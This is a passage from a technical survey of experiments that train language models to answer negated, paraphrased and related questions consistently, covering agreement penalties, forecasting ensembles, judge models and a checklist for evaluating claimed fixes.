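With all three terms, accuracy on facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for the control. Accuracy on chains was 91.4%, compared with 94.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The experiment met every criterion, although only eight of the ten runs stayed healthy, the minimum required for stability.

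The calibration term alone cut the median profit on negations by more than half, as the identity would suggest. Adding the agreement term cut it by a further factor of about 80. The calibration term didn't help between formats, so the improvement there came from the agreement term.

The evidence that the calibration term prevents collapse is weaker. In the same experiment, Dragonevskiy also began saving the model every 200 steps and keeping the copy with the best combination of accuracy and consistency on separate validation questions. Even without the calibration term, this could preserve a good copy from a run that later collapsed. The lower agreement weight probably wasn't essential, because four more runs with the original weight of 1 averaged 95.1% on chains. Separating the effects of the calibration term and the new selection rule would require runs with the rule but not the term.

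### Larger models and new tests

The method was less reliable on Qwen2.5-7B. With all three terms, the median profit on negations fell from 0.118 in the control to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts and another narrowly missed the stability criterion. The profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, slightly less than the required halving. Dragonevskiy later tried two runs with a lower agreement weight and two with a higher calibration weight. None of these collapsed, which suggests that the weights need adjusting for each model, but two runs per setting are too few to be sure.

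Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family, gave better results over six runs. Accuracy on facts was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% for the control, and five of the six runs were stable. The median profit on negations fell from 0.086 to almost zero, but the average fell only to 0.076, from 0.221, which leaves an average absolute gap of about 0.15. Most pairs had become consistent, while some remained badly inconsistent. The main Qwen results are medians, so they could hide a similar group of inconsistent pairs.

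Dragonevskiy also tested whether the improvement carried over to relations and wordings that the agreement term had never covered. These tests used different trained models.

| Test | Model and loss terms | Profit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Qwen2.5-1.5B, all three terms | 0.0015 | 0.020 for task only, 0.0036 before training |
| "And" | Qwen2.5-1.5B, task and agreement | 0.069 | 0.118 for task only, 0.070 before training |
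| New negation wording | Qwen2.5-1.5B, task and calibration | 0.128 | 0.118 on the trained wording |
| New negation wording | Phi-3.5-mini, all three terms | 0.0052 | 0.126 for the control |

The first two rows show that the agreement term mainly prevented damage from ordinary training. Transitivity improved slightly over the untrained model, but that model had almost no inconsistency to remove.

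The new wording replaced the Russian for "it is not the case that" with the Russian for "it is false that". Dragonevskiy no longer had the weights of the main Qwen models, so this test covers only the version without the agreement term and the Phi-3.5 models. Phi-3.5's profit was much higher than on the trained wording, where it was below 0.00001. But it was still 24 times lower than the control's, so the model had learned something more general than one phrase.

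In all these experiments, a program had information about which statements were related. Ordinary text doesn't come with that information, so Dragonevskiy also trained a small network to find profitable bets without it. Half of the bets were decoys that paired unrelated statements and could never guarantee a profit. By the end of training, the network put 75% of its stake on genuine pairs, up from about half. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B against this network also reduced the median profit on negations to zero. Accuracy was 83.6% on facts but only 73.5% on chains.

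The models were small, and the test questions came largely from the same templates as the training questions. Under those conditions, an agreement penalty can nearly eliminate the typical gap without reducing accuracy. The results don't show whether it would work on a leading model or on questions people write themselves.

### Rewarding a set of forecasts

Yuan and colleagues trained on larger sets of related questions. For each forecasting question, their system generates the negation, mutually exclusive alternatives where possible, and a series of questions in which each event implies the next. GPT-5.1 uses web search to forecast each question separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the forecasts and their reasons and produces a new probability for each question.

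They trained only the smaller model. Its loss gives roughly equal weight to accuracy on the original questions, consistency across the set, and closeness to GPT-5.1's forecasts. The generated questions have no recorded outcomes, so GPT-5.1's forecasts give the model a target for them.

Averaged over three training runs, the squared gap on negations fell by 89%, from 0.0468 to 0.0052, so the typical gap shrank from about 0.22 to 0.07. The Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138 on the original questions and from 0.176 to 0.141 on the negated ones, making accuracy almost equal on the two wordings after training.

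Yuan and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed. The inconsistency score in the table covers negations as well as larger sets of mutually exclusive outcomes.

| Version | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86.1% |
| Without the consistency term | −9.7% | −51.7% |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −81.7% |
| Repeated forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −57.8% |

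The consistency term made the forecasts more consistent but had no detectable effect on accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on reading the reasons. This makes sense because the reasons, unlike the numbers alone, can show which of two contradictory forecasts rests on better evidence.

The method doesn't make GPT-5.1 more consistent. To answer one question, the system has to generate and forecast about six others first, so it is closer to elaborate averaging than to a forecaster that gets both wordings right by itself. Training a forecaster only on outcomes isn't a reliable substitute. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, this training reduced the inconsistency score on paraphrases by a third but made negations less consistent.

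Andrews proposes training the answering model directly, with the penalty being the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its answers. A program would generate events with known logical relations, query the model about each one, and calculate the best set of bets against the answers. The program could describe the same event in several ways, so that contradictions between paraphrases also add to the penalty. Andrews and Sarkar add that this reward may be less noisy than one from a learned reward model, because a linear program calculates it exactly. Neither paper trains a model this way, but Dragonevskiy's agreement term is the same penalty applied to two answers at a time.

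Checking larger sets of related claims makes it harder for a model to pass with useless answers. A model that always answers 0.5 is consistent on every pair of a claim and its negation, but with three mutually exclusive outcomes it gives a bettor a guaranteed profit of 1/6. The loss still needs a term for accuracy, because a model could pass by always answering 1/3 for each outcome and 2/3 for each negation.

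### Risks of training for consistency

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train language models for consistency in general. A developer specifies how two inputs are related and how their outputs should be related. For example, paraphrasing an input should not change the answer. Training can then impose the relation as a strict constraint, penalize violations of it, or move the model toward the nearest distribution of answers that satisfies it.

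Their rule for factual consistency is that contradictory statements should get contradictory answers. This works for exact opposites but not for contraries. "The Meiji era began in 1700" and "The Meiji era began in 1800" contradict each other, and both are false. Read literally, the rule would penalize a model for correctly rejecting both.

A faulty pair does more harm in training than in testing, because it teaches the model a mistake rather than just producing a misleading score. If the pair is "The answer is good" and "The answer is bad", an agreement penalty will push the probabilities of the two statements to sum to one, even though a mediocre answer is neither good nor bad.

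Pres and colleagues also warn that a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving answers too cautious to be useful. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behavior. They cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in models built to study the problem.

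### Judges and reward models

Reversed examples are easy to add when training an LLM judge. If a labeled comparison shows that response A is better, the correct answer to "Which is worse?" is B, so every existing example yields a second one without new labeling. Training on both orders of the responses addresses a different problem, position bias, and wouldn't correct a judge that picks the better response when asked for the worse one.

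Consistency training has helped with a different problem in judge models. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a chatbot's reply broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, and also asked about each rule separately. The judges often reported a violation when given one rule alone but none when given all 57, even though breaking one rule means breaking the set.

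The researchers recorded Gemma-4-31B's verdicts on individual rules, then used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts on the whole set that agreed with those records. On new cases, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules. It still used "yes", "no" and "unsure", so it had not become consistent by giving one answer to everything.

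Training two conflicting answers to agree requires deciding which one to change. Liao and colleagues moved the verdicts on the whole set toward those on individual rules, but they consider the opposite direction equally valid, and they had no correct verdicts to compare against. For reversed choices, Song and colleagues' judges were more accurate when asked "Which is worse?" than when asked "Which is better?", so training a judge's answers to the first question to match its answers to the second could make it copy mistakes from the less accurate answers.

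In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model so that its descriptions of when it refuses requests agreed with what it did. The effect depended on whether they changed the descriptions or the behavior. Changing the descriptions made them more honest, and another model's success at predicting refusals from them rose from 36% to 92%. The model became safer when they changed its behavior instead, with its failure rate on a test of harmful requests falling from 15.0% to 0.5%.

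For reward models, *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) adds a consistency term that links the scores of neighboring parts of a single response. It doesn't compare scores under different prompts.

None of these experiments on judges, self-descriptions and reward models tests negated questions or reversed choices, so they leave open whether paired training would fix either. For a reward model, the test could add a penalty to the usual preference loss:

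$$-\log\sigma\big(r(q,A)-r(q,B)\big) + \lambda\big(\sigma(m)+\sigma(\bar m)-1\big)^2$$

Here $m$ and $\bar m$ are the yes-minus-no margins for a claim and its negation. With the earlier invented margins of 1.4 and 0.3, the penalty is about 0.14 before weighting. A model could reduce the penalty to zero by scoring "yes" and "no" equally under every prompt, so the preference data should include factual questions with known yes-or-no answers.

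### Checking a claimed fix

A small gap after training isn't enough to show that a fix works. Anyone judging one should look for these tests:

1. **Unseen wordings.** The test should include negations that the training data did not contain, and questions written by people as well as by templates. The gap may grow somewhat, but it should stay well below the control's.
2. **Unseen logical relations.** A model trained on negations should also face questions about "and", mutually exclusive labels or reversed choices. The untrained model needs to do badly on the chosen relation, or there will be little to improve.
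3. **Accuracy.** The results should show accuracy separately for the original and negated wordings. An average could hide a loss on the wording that people use most.
4. **Informativeness.** Probabilities should vary between questions and separate true statements from false ones. They should stay near 0.5 for yes-or-no questions about invented things, where the model has nothing to go on.
5. **Several seeds.** Repeated runs with different random seeds show how often training collapses. The report should include the failed runs, and average gaps as well as medians.
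6. **A matched control.** The control should use the same data, number of steps and rule for choosing the final model, with only the agreement term removed. If the data includes labeled negations, the control will probably improve too, and only the remaining difference is due to the agreement term.
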